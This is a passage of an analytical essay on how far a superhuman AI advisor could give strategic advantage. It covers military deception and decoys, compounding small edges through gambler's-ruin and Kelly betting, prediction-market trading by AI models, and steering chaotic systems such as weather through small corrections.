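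Visible preparations are more convincing than words because they use up resources, which keeps feints rare. Suppose attackers always gather forces opposite one of two sites, but 10% of them choose the wrong site as a feint. An analyst who sees the forces should put the chance of an attack there at 90%, and even a perfect reasoner will be wrong one time in ten. If feints took no resources and half of all attackers used them, seeing the forces would not help the analyst predict the target.

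Hendricks and McAfee model an attacker who divides resources between the real attack and misdirection. If the defender sees the attacker's plans only vaguely, the attacker always puts more resources into the real attack than into misdirection. If the defender sees them clearly, the attacker feints only some of the time, but each feint takes more than half of the resources. This is probably because a defender who can see where the larger force is will be misled only if that force is in the wrong place. An analyst with good sensors can therefore weaken an attack even when the feint succeeds, because less than half of the resources are left for the real attack.

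### Will AI lift the fog of war?

Many military planners have expected better sensors and computers to make hiding almost impossible. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) cites several analysts who fear that AI could locate mobile missiles and submarines by combining data from many sensors. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study for the US Air Force, examines how to combine intelligence sources in this way to find and track targets.

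Lin was reviewing a book by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who thinks that AI may thicken the fog of war. Geist has two main arguments:

1. Information can be wrong. A report of troop movements may be an enemy trick, and a sensor may be faulty. To decide which reports to trust, an analyst needs a theory that the reports themselves can't supply.
2. Many different arrangements of forces may fit the same data. Each new report can rule some out, but it also makes the calculation harder, and the time required can grow faster than computers improve.

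The second argument could limit a real advisor, though not one that reasons perfectly and instantly, because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Lin notes that the hard cases may be rare in practice and that an approximate answer is often good enough. But an enemy may create hard cases deliberately, and Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest that deceivers could also exploit the errors in approximate answers.

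The first argument applies to any intelligence, but it seems too strong if it means that data can never reveal which sources are reliable. An advisor could compare radar with photographs and intercepted messages, or check a source's old reports against later events. A deceiver could defeat these checks only by making every source misleading in a consistent way.

AI could help with that too. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that decide what to hide and what to fake. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, recommends that the US military use more deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the machines in the report might direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes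 reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

Techniques for generating fake pictures could also produce false radar, heat or sound signals. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) notes that some of this material is meant for other machines rather than people. A program that detects fakes has to learn from genuine examples, and Geist and Blumenthal point out that an army could spoil those examples by mixing fakes into its own real signals.

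The hiding side has another advantage, because it knows its own forces and can test decoys on its own sensors before using them. Lin adds that states would respond if their weapons became easier to find. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, dropped metal strips to create false echoes, and flew lower. But the finder can adapt too, so these examples don't show which side will be ahead at a given time.

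Analysis can defeat deception without being perfect. Suppose a state has 20 launchers and 80 identical-looking decoys, and its enemy has 40 missiles that each destroy one target. Firing at random would destroy 8 launchers on average and leave 12 to retaliate. If an advisor could recognize 60 of the decoys, only 40 targets would remain and the missiles could destroy them all. To be as safe as before against an advisor who recognizes three quarters of its decoys, the state would need 320 of them instead of 80.

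### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used decoys. Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in August 2022 that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. That figure comes from the side that built the decoys, and it doesn't show how many decoys Russia ignored. Russia has since mixed cheap decoy drones into its air attacks to make Ukraine waste ammunition.

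In August 2024 Ukraine gathered thousands of troops near the border and surprised Russia by invading the Kursk region, even though drones and satellites were watching the area closely. But drones have made it so dangerous to mass vehicles near the front that soldiers there often move in groups of two or three. An army can evidently still hide its plans for a few days, even in places where it can't hide a column of tanks.

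New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, lists uncrewed vehicles, AI and commercial sensors among the technologies changing military deception. The decoys that worked in Ukraine fooled human analysts and fairly simple targeting systems. A wooden launcher might not fool an advisor that compared its heat, its radar reflection and the tracks leading to it.

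### What hiding costs

Many sensors can expose a deception that would fool any one of them. Suppose decoys are so good that a sensor reports a real force 60% of the time at the true site and 50% of the time at the false one. A single report from a site raises the probability that it is the true one from 50% to only 55%. But if 200 sensors each make independent errors, about 120 will report a force at the true site and about 100 at the false one. An analyst who started with even odds and counted 120 reports from one site should be 98% sure that it was the true one.

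The calculation fails if all the sensors are wrong in the same way. Two hundred cameras pointed at an inflatable tank provide little more evidence than one. A heat sensor or a spy in the fuel depot might add much more, so the deceiver has to give the decoy a warm engine and a believable supply of fuel. Each additional kind of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, and eventually a real tank may be cheaper.

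Hiding also slows down the side that hides. India's engineers lost most of their daylight hours to it. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones smuggled into the country in trucks, after more than 18 months of preparation by its own account. Submarines have to move slowly to stay quiet, and a launcher crew that keeps radio silence may be slow to receive orders. A superior analyst could therefore benefit its owner even if it found nothing, provided that fear of it slowed the enemy.

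Geist and Blumenthal note that deception uses resources a commander could direct against the enemy, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. Hidden strength also can't deter anyone. When China secretly moved an army into Korea in 1950, it achieved a devastating surprise but, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed, gave up the chance to deter the American advance. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence has to convince its enemies that it has the weapons while hiding where they are.

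Widespread deception could also make every state less secure. Geist and Blumenthal expect governments that can't tell what their rivals are hiding to spend more and stay on higher alert. Even if a government sincerely opened its bases to inspectors, its rivals might suspect that it had staged the display.

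## Can many small short-range advantages add up to dominance?

Operation Fortitude mattered because so much depended on one judgement about where the Allies would land. A party that makes thousands of small judgements can be wrong about many of them and still succeed overall. Casinos make money this way. On an American roulette wheel, the casino wins a bet on red 20 times in 38, or about 53% of the time, without predicting where the ball will stop. An advisor that can see only a few days ahead might likewise give its owner a slight advantage in a great many decisions.

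### How repetition magnifies a small edge

Suppose two rivals play a series of contests, each staking one unit of wealth every time, until one of them has nothing left. The favoured side wins each contest with probability p, here 51%, and loses with probability q, here 49%. If each side starts with n units, the favoured side ruins its rival with probability

1 / (1 + (q/p)^n)

This result, a case of what mathematicians call the gambler's ruin, has a short proof:

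1. To ruin its rival, the favoured side has to win n more contests than it loses.
2. Take any series of results that ends this way and reverse every result. The new series ends with the favoured side's ruin.
3. The original series contains n more wins than losses, so it is (p/q)^n times as likely as its reverse.
4. Every winning series pairs with a losing one in this way, so the odds on the favoured side are (p/q)^n to 1.

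| Units each side starts with | Chance that the favoured side ruins its rival | Average number of contests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 99 |
| 100 | 98% | 4,820 |

A favoured side with too little wealth may not last long enough to benefit. If it starts with i units out of a total of N, its chance of ruining its rival is

(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

With 10 units against 100, it succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 9% without an edge. With 100 units against 1,000, it succeeds 98% of the time, because it can survive a long run of bad luck.

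### How much to stake

A bettor who can reinvest winnings does better to stake a fixed share of current wealth than a fixed amount. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, worked out the share that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the bettor stakes a share f on an even-money bet, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth rate per bet is therefore

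g = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when f equals p − q, which is 2% if p is 51%. It is then about 0.0002 per bet, so over 10,000 bets wealth typically grows by a factor of e², or about seven. About one bettor in six still ends up with less than they started with.

The table shows the result of 10,000 such bets for someone who starts with 1 unit. Half of all bettors would do better than the typical result and half would do worse.

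| Share of wealth staked each time | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 2% | 7.4 | 55 |
| 4% | 1.0 | About 3,000 |
| 6% | 0.002 | About 160,000 |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few lucky bettors become enormously rich. The typical bettor who stakes 6% loses almost everything, even though every bet is in their favor.

This makes overconfidence very expensive. Someone who has a 51% chance of winning but believes it is 53% would calculate that the best stake is 6%. An advisor's owner therefore needs to know how good the advice is, as well as which side to take.

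The growth rate of a bettor's money rises roughly with the square of their edge. A bettor with a 55% chance of winning each bet can double their money in about 140 bets, while one with a 51% chance needs about 3,500.

### When more bets stop helping

Ten thousand bets are worth much less if they tend to win or lose together. Suppose an advisor recommends trades in 1,000 companies, but every recommendation depends partly on the same view about interest rates. If that view is wrong, many of the trades will lose at once. When every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, N bets reduce the role of luck only as much as this number of independent ones:

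N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between bets is 0.05, ten bets are worth about 7 independent ones, 100 are worth about 17, and no number is worth more than 20. Someone who wins 51% of bets on average will finish ahead about 98% of the time after 10,000 independent bets with equal stakes. With a correlation of 0.05, that falls to roughly 54%, and more bets of the same kind barely raise it.

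Investors often use a rule that Richard Grinold published in 1989 to compare skill with the number of bets:

information ratio = skill × √breadth

The information ratio is an investor's average gain over a benchmark, divided by how much that gain usually varies. It can be estimated by multiplying skill, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, by the square root of breadth, the number of independent forecasts. A forecaster who calls 51% of 50-50 contests correctly has a skill of 0.02, so 10,000 independent forecasts give a ratio of 2. One who calls 60% correctly has a skill of 0.2 and needs only 100 forecasts for the same ratio. AI can make forecasts for little money, which should increase breadth, but only if those forecasts don't all share the same mistakes.

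A small edge can therefore grow into a commanding lead if:

- the contests are numerous and nearly independent;
- the winner can reinvest its gains at equally good odds;
- the winner can survive its losses;
- the rival keeps playing and doesn't adapt.

### What markets do to an edge

Investors can make thousands of trades a day and reinvest their profits, so financial markets are a good place to test how far an edge can grow. The Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, is probably the most impressive case. In *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a 2019 history of the firm, Gregory Zuckerman reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. A senior figure at the firm told a friend that it was right on only 50.75% of its trades.

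At a steady 66% a year, $1 million would have grown to more than $6 trillion over those 31 years. The fund actually made about $100 billion in trading profits, because Renaissance could not keep reinvesting them at the same rate of return. It limited the fund to around $10 billion and regularly paid out the gains.

Such a limit exists mainly because large trades move prices. Suppose a share is worth 1% more than its price, and every $1 million that a fund spends on it raises the average price the fund pays by 0.1%. The fund would make a profit of $9,000 if it spent $1 million and $25,000 if it spent $5 million. It would make nothing if it spent $10 million, because it would pay the full value of the shares.

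Advantages also shrink when other people learn about them. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academic papers had claimed could predict share returns. Profits from these patterns were 26% lower after each study's data ended, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop may partly reflect patterns that were never real, but the further drop after publication suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them. An advisor that kept its methods secret might avoid some of this loss.

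Competition is unlikely to remove every profit. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would gather it because they couldn't recover the cost. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) cite a later model in which uninformed traders survive because informed traders pay for their information. A trader whose advisor made research much cheaper could exploit pricing errors too small to interest anyone else, but rivals could do the same once they had similar advisors.

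### When other traders copy the winner

Trading on a forecast gives rivals a clue to it. When a famous investor such as Warren Buffett buys shares in a company, other people often buy them too, which raises the price. The higher price benefits an investor who has finished buying but hurts one who planned to buy more.

A public ledger records every trade on the prediction market Polymarket, so anyone can watch this happen. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* examined bets on major military events. Accounts that traded like insiders bet first, and large traders and bots followed. The suspected insiders earned the highest rate of return, but the followers had more money to bet and took most of the total profit. The Collective points out that armies and intelligence agencies could watch the same trades. A government that traded on its advisor's military forecasts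 might therefore warn its enemy.

Copying works less well on ordinary bets. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) built a system that used real money to copy profitable Polymarket accounts in October 2026. In 13 of its 20 purchases it paid more than the account it was copying, typically by about one cent per one-dollar contract, and it lost $3.04 of the $20 it spent. A simulated test with 283 purchases made $44, but would have lost $12 without its most profitable trade.

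Twenty purchases are too few to show that copying generally fails, but the price difference shows why it might. If a trader has an edge of one cent per contract, a follower who pays a cent more gains nothing. If the trader instead has a secret that will move the price from 10 cents to a dollar, followers can pay several cents more and still make a large profit. Copying therefore threatens an advisor's large and obvious advantages more than its many small ones.

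### Are AI traders making money?

A few traders earn large profits on prediction markets. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of all profits. They doubt that inside information explains the biggest winners' success. Successful users mostly posted offers at their own prices and waited for someone to accept, while unsuccessful users accepted offers that others had posted.

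In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, written for Bloomberg, Silverman, Popper and Patino counted a Polymarket account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 in total. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, these accounts together made $131 million at the expense of everyone else. Most bots lost money, but 823 accounts made more than $100,000 each.

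The economist Joshua Della Vedova, who devised this definition of a bot, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots did. They lost because they bought late and at bad prices. Someone who pays 65 cents for contracts that pay a dollar 60% of the time is usually right, but loses 5 cents per contract on average. The bots' advantage was mainly in speed and price, so it is little evidence of whether AI can forecast better than the market.

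A similar group dominated trading on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, before the 2024 election. Crane and Strumpf (2026) found in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that users who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the money traded. These users earned the highest return of any group, and people who made only one trade earned the lowest.

Language models did badly when they first traded by themselves. In early 2026, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. After 57 days, every model had lost 16% to 31% of its money. On Polymarket, where the models could search for their own markets, they lost only about 1% on average in a month. Models that did more research did not do noticeably better.

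Newer models look more promising. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 models and simulated bets based on them at the prices available at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly more accurate than the market, and their simulated bets returned between 27% and 39%.

Such a small lead in accuracy can produce returns this large because the bets were biggest where a model disagreed most with the market. Suppose a model puts the chance of an event at p, the market price is q, and the true chance is r. If the model buys 2(p − q) contracts, or bets against the event when this number is negative, its average profit is

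2(p − q)(r − q) = (q − r)² − (p − r)² + (p − q)²

The difference (q − r)² − (p − r)² is the model's expected lead over the market in Brier score, and (p − q)² measures how far apart their forecasts are. A model that is more accurate than the market therefore makes a profit on average, before costs. A less accurate model can also profit. If the market's probability is 50%, the model's is 90% and the true probability is 60%, the model is further from the truth but still bets on the right side. In the simulation, one version of GPT-5.5 was slightly less accurate than the market and still returned 17%.

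Gu and colleagues prove that only bets sized in essentially this way, using the Brier score or a similar rule, guarantee a profit on average whenever the forecaster forecasts better than the market. Kelly's formula did especially badly in their simulations because it sizes bets as if the model's probabilities were correct.

The simulations assumed that no bet, however large, would move the price. This is least realistic for fortunes large enough to matter strategically. Gu and colleagues also ran a small test with real money, in which an AI trader turned $200 into $361 on Kalshi in 26 days. That is a gain of 80%, but it falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades. The test shows that an AI trader can make money after fees, but not that it could do so reliably or with much larger sums.

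### Will the best forecaster end up owning the market?

Economists have asked whether traders with accurate beliefs eventually take everyone else's money. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* how this could happen in a simple market. Suppose either A or B happens in each round, and the true chance of A is 60%. Leila knows this, while Tom thinks the chance is 50%. They start with equal wealth, spend the same share of it each round, and divide the rest between bets on A and B in proportion to the chances they assign.

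The price of a bet on A is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. At first it is 55 cents for a contract that pays a dollar. Each time A happens, the ratio of Leila's wealth to Tom's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5. Each time B happens, it falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5. On a typical run, the market gradually comes to reflect her belief:

| Rounds | Leila's share of the wealth | Price of a bet on A |
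|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55.0 cents |
| 10 | 55% | 55.5 cents |
| 50 | 73% | 57.3 cents |
| 100 | 88% | 58.8 cents |
| 200 | 98% | 59.8 cents |

If A's true chance were 51% instead of 60%, and Leila knew it, she would need about 10,000 rounds to reach 88%.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proves a more general version of this result. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out those who don't. A trader only has to predict better than the actual competition, not perfectly. If Leila thought the chance was 58%, she would still drive Tom out, and the price would settle at 58 cents.

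Patience can matter more than accuracy. Suppose Leila spends 5% of her wealth each round and Tom spends 2%. Tom predicts less accurately, which costs him about 2% a round relative to Leila, but he saves 3% more, so he eventually holds nearly all of their combined wealth. Similarly, a state with a superb advisor could fall behind a less well-informed rival that invested more of its income.

The results also depend on what people can bet on. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that accurate traders need not win if markets are incomplete, meaning that some risks can't be traded. For example, overoptimistic investors may push the price of an asset so high that people with accurate beliefs sensibly spend more now and save less. The optimists then end up with more of the wealth. Real markets are very incomplete, since nobody can buy a contract on most of what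 might happen in the next ten years.

Tom also never learns in this example, though his losses are evidence that he is wrong. If someone began by thinking his theory and Leila's equally likely, and updated by Bayes' rule, their confidence in hers would rise exactly as fast as her share of the money, reaching 88% when she had 88% of it. A rival with an open mind could therefore change strategy or stop betting before losing everything.

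### Which strategic contests repeat?

States and companies compete in many ways, and some are much more like a long series of bets than others.

| Contest | What repeats | What could stop small gains from adding up |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Purchases, sales and contracts | Partners can refuse bad terms |
| Research | Choices of which experiments to run | Rivals copy results, and one wrong theory can spoil many projects |
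| Cyber defence | Attempts to break in | One flaw can expose many systems |
| Election campaigns | Tests of messages and advertisements | A national swing affects every district at once |
| Major war | Very little | Defeat may be final |

Research probably suits an advisor best, because a failed experiment rarely ruins a laboratory and a successful one can make later work easier. Suppose 12% of one laboratory's experiments succeed and 10% of its rival's do, and each success makes a laboratory 1% more productive. After 1,000 experiments each, the better laboratory would have about 120 successes to its rival's 100 and would be about 22% more productive, which is a valuable lead but far from dominance. The lead would grow faster if higher productivity let the laboratory run more experiments, and more slowly if the rival could read its papers.

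In cyber defence, repetition favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt to break into a network has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in. An advisor that helped the defender halve the chance per attempt would reduce this to 39%, so the defender still couldn't count on keeping the attacker out.

A campaign can test thousands of advertisements and use the best ones, but the benefit is limited because voters' choices are correlated. If the economy collapses in October, the governing party will lose votes almost everywhere, however well it chose its advertisements. The election also settles who governs for several years, so the losing side can't quickly win power back with slightly better messages.

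Repeating a small advantage helps least when a single contest can decide the outcome. An advisor that raised a state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 51% would be of almost no use to a government deciding whether to fight.

The losing side in a long competition may also raise the stakes. In the gambler's ruin example, a weaker side with 100 units has a 2% chance of winning if it stakes one unit at a time. If it can force a single contest for everything, its chance rises to 49%. A state that expects a rival's advisor to wear it down through years of slightly better decisions therefore has a reason to provoke a crisis early, while the odds are still nearly even. To prevent this, the favoured side might have to share enough of its gains to make a slow decline more attractive than a gamble.

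## Can events be steered without being foreseen?

A planner who can act many times can also get around the limits on foresight by correcting course as events unfold. The crew of a small boat can't predict individual waves, but they can reach port by checking the compass and turning the wheel. This works because many paths lead to the port.

The main reply to arguments from unpredictability is that events can be steered without being foreseen. Commenters made this point repeatedly in the online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay. One proposed asking an oracle for plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. Another noted that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. A critic gave the example of fusion reactors, where the hot plasma is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems didn't hold it in place.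 The critic argued that quick corrections can make up for poor predictions or weak pushes, and vice versa.

To steer a system, a planner has to know roughly what each action will do, but that prediction has to hold only until the next chance to act. One commenter objected that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it, which is true in this limited sense.

### Correcting instead of forecasting

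Suppose a spacecraft has to stay within 10 km of a point where the forces on it balance. The balance is unstable, so the craft's distance from the point doubles every day. Engineers can locate the craft to within 1 km, so each correction puts it back within 1 km of the point.

An error δ grows to δe^(λΔt) in the time Δt between corrections, as in the horizon formula. Here λ is ln 2 per day, or about 0.69.

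| Time between corrections | Growth of the error | Greatest distance from the point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 times | 2 km |
| 3 days | 8 times | 8 km |
| 1 week | 128 times | 128 km |

If the engineers can place the craft to within 1 km, daily corrections keep it well inside the limit for as long as the fuel lasts. With weekly corrections and the same accuracy, it could cross the limit in a little over three days, so they would have to place it to within about 80 metres. To leave it alone for a year, they would have to place it to within about 10⁻¹⁰⁶ metres, which quantum uncertainty rules out.

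Replanning likewise reduces how far ahead a strategist must predict. A company that reviews its plans every month mainly needs to foresee what will happen before it can next change course. An AI that replanned like this would not need the long chains of exact predictions that Barak and Edelman think impossible. But it would then be making a series of short-range decisions, and they expect people with AI assistants to keep up with it on those.

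### Small pushes in a chaotic system

Chaos can even make steering easier, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to use this:

1. A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating patterns. It could follow any of them forever if nothing disturbed it, but the slightest disturbance drives it away.
2. The controller records the system's behaviour, finds some of these patterns and picks the most useful one. This doesn't require knowing the system's equations.
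3. The controller waits until the system happens to come close to the chosen pattern.
4. It then slightly adjusts something it can control, so that the system moves back towards the pattern, and repeats this whenever the system starts to drift.

The logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x), has a simple pattern of this kind at 0.75, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. Near that value, errors double at each step. Suppose a controller can measure x to within 0.0001 and can add or subtract up to 0.01 after each step. It waits until x falls between 0.74 and 0.76, which takes more than a hundred steps on average, and then moves x to 0.75. Pushes of 0.0003 or less will then hold x there indefinitely, even though an error of 0.0001 in the starting value ruined a forecast of the same map by step 13.

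The controller has to wait longer if its pushes are smaller, about ten times as long if it can change x by only 0.001. Ott and colleagues also found that random noise can occasionally knock the system away from the pattern, after which the controller has to wait for it to return. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait by using the system's sensitivity to send it quickly towards the target.

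Small pushes can hold a system only in patterns it could already follow. The controller could make x alternate between about 0.35 and 0.90, because the map turns each of these numbers into the other. But holding x at 0.6 would take a push of 0.36 at every step, because the map turns 0.6 into 0.96. Ott and colleagues still consider chaos a great advantage where their method is practical, because a system that already repeats regularly has no such choice of patterns. Experimenters soon used the method to switch a physical system between two patterns at will.

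### Steering simulated weather

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, applied the idea to Lorenz's 1963 model. A graph of the model's three variables looks like a butterfly, and the system circles one wing for a while before switching unpredictably to the other. Miyoshi and Sun aimed to keep the system in one wing.

One run of the model represented nature, and the controller received only inaccurate observations of it. After each observation, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared one that switched with one that didn't, and used the difference to choose a series of small pushes.

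With forecasts four circuits long, pushes of about 3% of the typical observation error worked. A successful run stayed in one wing for more than 100 circuits, over 25 times the length of the forecasts. But random pushes did not work, and control rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits, so the controller still needed some foresight. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a later method that worked with shorter forecasts but needed larger pushes. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) also used small pushes to avoid extreme events in another simple model.

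More recent work has used realistic weather models. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues tried to weaken a simulated cyclone by removing water vapour near the sea surface. Every hour for three days, their controller made a one-hour forecast and chose where to remove vapour next. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, but not in the one with the smallest interventions. The area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 km², compared with about 100,000 km² in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean.

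These interventions would still be very hard to carry out. The controller had to cut evaporation by roughly 25–50% in each area and move to a new place as the storm changed. It also had far more detailed observations than real forecasters get. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that cyclones are controllable. From 1962 to 1981, an American project tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide, but found no reliable effect.

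In Japan, a government-funded programme has simulated the heavy rain on Kyushu in August 2021. According to JST's *Progress Report*, adding offshore structures to the simulation reduced total rainfall in the target area by about 20%. In the programme's simulation of another storm, larger structures increased rain just behind them but reduced it further downwind, so protecting one town might flood another.

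### Could anyone steer the whole atmosphere?

Miyoshi argues that controlling the weather is mathematically like fitting a simulation to observations. As RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) explains, forecasters repeatedly adjust a simulation until it matches nature. A controller would adjust nature until it matched a chosen simulation, such as one in which a typhoon does no damage.

Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, concludes from the same comparison that steering the global atmosphere would require changes too large for anyone to make. Forecasters have to make changes that large to the simulated atmosphere to keep a global simulation close to nature.

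Steering a single region is more realistic, but errors flow in from outside. Sawada estimates that control can keep the region closer to its target than it was at the start for a time of about

T = (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E₁ / (bE₂)]

Here γ is the rate at which the controls shrink errors inside the region, and b measures how strongly the surroundings affect the region. E₁ and E₂ are the initial differences between the actual and desired states, inside and outside the region. Making the controls ten times stronger adds at most 2.3/λ to the time control lasts, just as measuring ten times more accurately adds 2.3/λ to a forecast. Sawada's simulations of a simpler chaotic system followed this formula only roughly, but control always failed eventually.

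By the same formula, control also lasts longer when the target differs from the natural weather only inside the region, because E₂ is then small. An advisor could therefore help by choosing a goal that is easy to reach, as well as by working out the pushes.

### How much information does steering require?

Corrections work only if the controller keeps learning where the system is. Suppose it knows the spacecraft is somewhere in a 2 km stretch, and a day later that stretch has grown to 4 km. Learning whether the craft is in the left half cuts the stretch back to 2 km. One such yes-or-no answer, or one bit, each day is just enough to stop the uncertainty from growing.

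The general result is the data-rate theorem. To stabilize a system, the controller needs information about it at an average rate R of at least

R = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / ln 2

bits per unit of time, where the sum includes every positive Lyapunov exponent. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, prove a version for holding a smoothly changing system at a chosen resting point. The proof has a simple core:

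1. Between messages, the range of possible states expands. If errors in one direction double and errors in another triple, its area grows sixfold.
2. A message of R bits can distinguish at most 2^R cases, so at best it divides the range by 2^R.
3. The range shrinks only if 2^R is larger than the growth factor. Taking logarithms gives the minimum rate.

This means one bit per doubling time for each direction in which errors grow. The rate for the simplified pinball table would be about 2.3 bits per bounce. At the doubling times measured in guinea-pig neurons, it would be 100 to 200 bits per second for each such direction.

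*Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that the formula is not automatically the right threshold far from a resting point. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) shows that keeping a chaotic system within a region can require less information, because some of the instability may never carry it outside. In the logistic map, for example, holding x at 0.75 takes at least one bit per step, but keeping it between 0 and 1 takes none, because it stays in that range without control. A planner who can accept many outcomes therefore needs less information than one who wants a particular outcome.

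### Consulting an advisor once a month

The theorem sets a minimum average rate, so an advisor could send occasional long messages instead of frequent short ones. For the spacecraft, weekly advice would need at least 7 bits and monthly advice at least 30. Thirty bits is only about four letters of ordinary computer text, so message length is not an obstacle.

The answer is hard to make accurate enough. To give 30 useful bits, the advisor would have to know the craft's position to about a billionth of the permitted range, which requires measurements that better reasoning can't supply. The engineers would also have to move the craft just as precisely.

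The owner could instead ask the advisor for a rule, such as "if the craft drifts left, push right". A simple autopilot could then apply the rule every minute, using fresh readings from its sensors. The advisor's intelligence would be needed only to design the rule. A thermostat similarly keeps a house warm without a weather forecast.

A government building a railway could probably consult its advisor once a month and lose little. During a cyberattack that spreads in seconds, it could not wait for a committee to read the advice, so it would need to have approved an automatic response beforehand. An advisor that takes no actions could therefore still help to steer very fast events by writing the rule for such a response, but its owner would have to trust that rule in situations that nobody had anticipated.

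### Plans that need little foresight

Some plans succeed in many possible futures, so they need little prediction and few corrections. One way to make such a plan is to keep options open. Suppose two battery designs are equally likely to become the standard. A factory costs 50 to build and brings in 100 if it makes the winning design and nothing otherwise. Building now breaks even on average. Waiting a year until the winner is clear loses 10 in sales but guarantees a profit of 40. Perfect foresight would raise the profit to 50, so it is worth only 10 to an owner who can wait.

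General resources also help when nobody knows what is coming. Spare hospital beds are useful in an epidemic, a heatwave or a war. They cost money while they stand empty, so deciding how many to keep still requires a rough estimate of how likely emergencies are.

Planners can also remove the source of the uncertainty. A farmer with a reservoir has less need to know when it will rain, and a factory with a long-term electricity contract has less need to predict the price. One of Heninger's critics suggests changing tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build homes on exposed coasts. That would reduce hurricane damage without anyone predicting or steering storms.

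When uncertainty remains, a planner can choose an action that does fairly well in most futures. Suppose five futures are possible. A specialized plan earns 10 if it fits the future that occurs and nothing otherwise, while a general plan earns 6 in all five. The general plan is better unless the planner is more than 60% sure which future will occur. Perfect foresight would still raise the payoff from 6 to 10, so general plans reduce the value of forecasting but don't eliminate it.

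Governments and companies already use all of these methods, so a superhuman advisor would have an edge only if it found better plans than its rivals could, such as a cheaper reservoir or an option that nobody else had noticed. Chaos sets no obvious limit on finding such plans.

### When steering fails

Steering requires observation, enough power to change the outcome, and time to use it. Suppose the spacecraft's thrusters can move it at most 5 km a day. If it is 6 km from the balance point after one day's correction, it will drift to 12 km by the next day, and the thrusters can bring it back only to 7 km. After the next three corrections it will be 9, 13 and 21 km away. The engineers may know exactly where it is and what is happening, but they acted too late to bring it back.

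Slow feedback can be just as damaging. A government that changes how schools teach reading may wait ten years to see the effect on employment, so it gets few chances to correct a mistake. Calculations can also take too long. JST notes that ordinary simulations are too slow to work out a weather intervention before the moment to act has passed. Hiroshima University's *Development of weather intervention methods supporting future disaster mitigation* describes a search method that reduces the computation. It found useful reductions in simulated rainfall after only a few trials, though the team warns that this may not hold for other kinds of weather.

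One-shot events allow no correction. Allied commanders could postpone the Normandy landing by a day because of bad weather, but they could not launch it, see how it went and try again. A state considering a surprise attack on a rival's missile launchers is in the same position, because any launchers that survive the first strike may fire back. In such cases the owner depends on the advisor's forecast.

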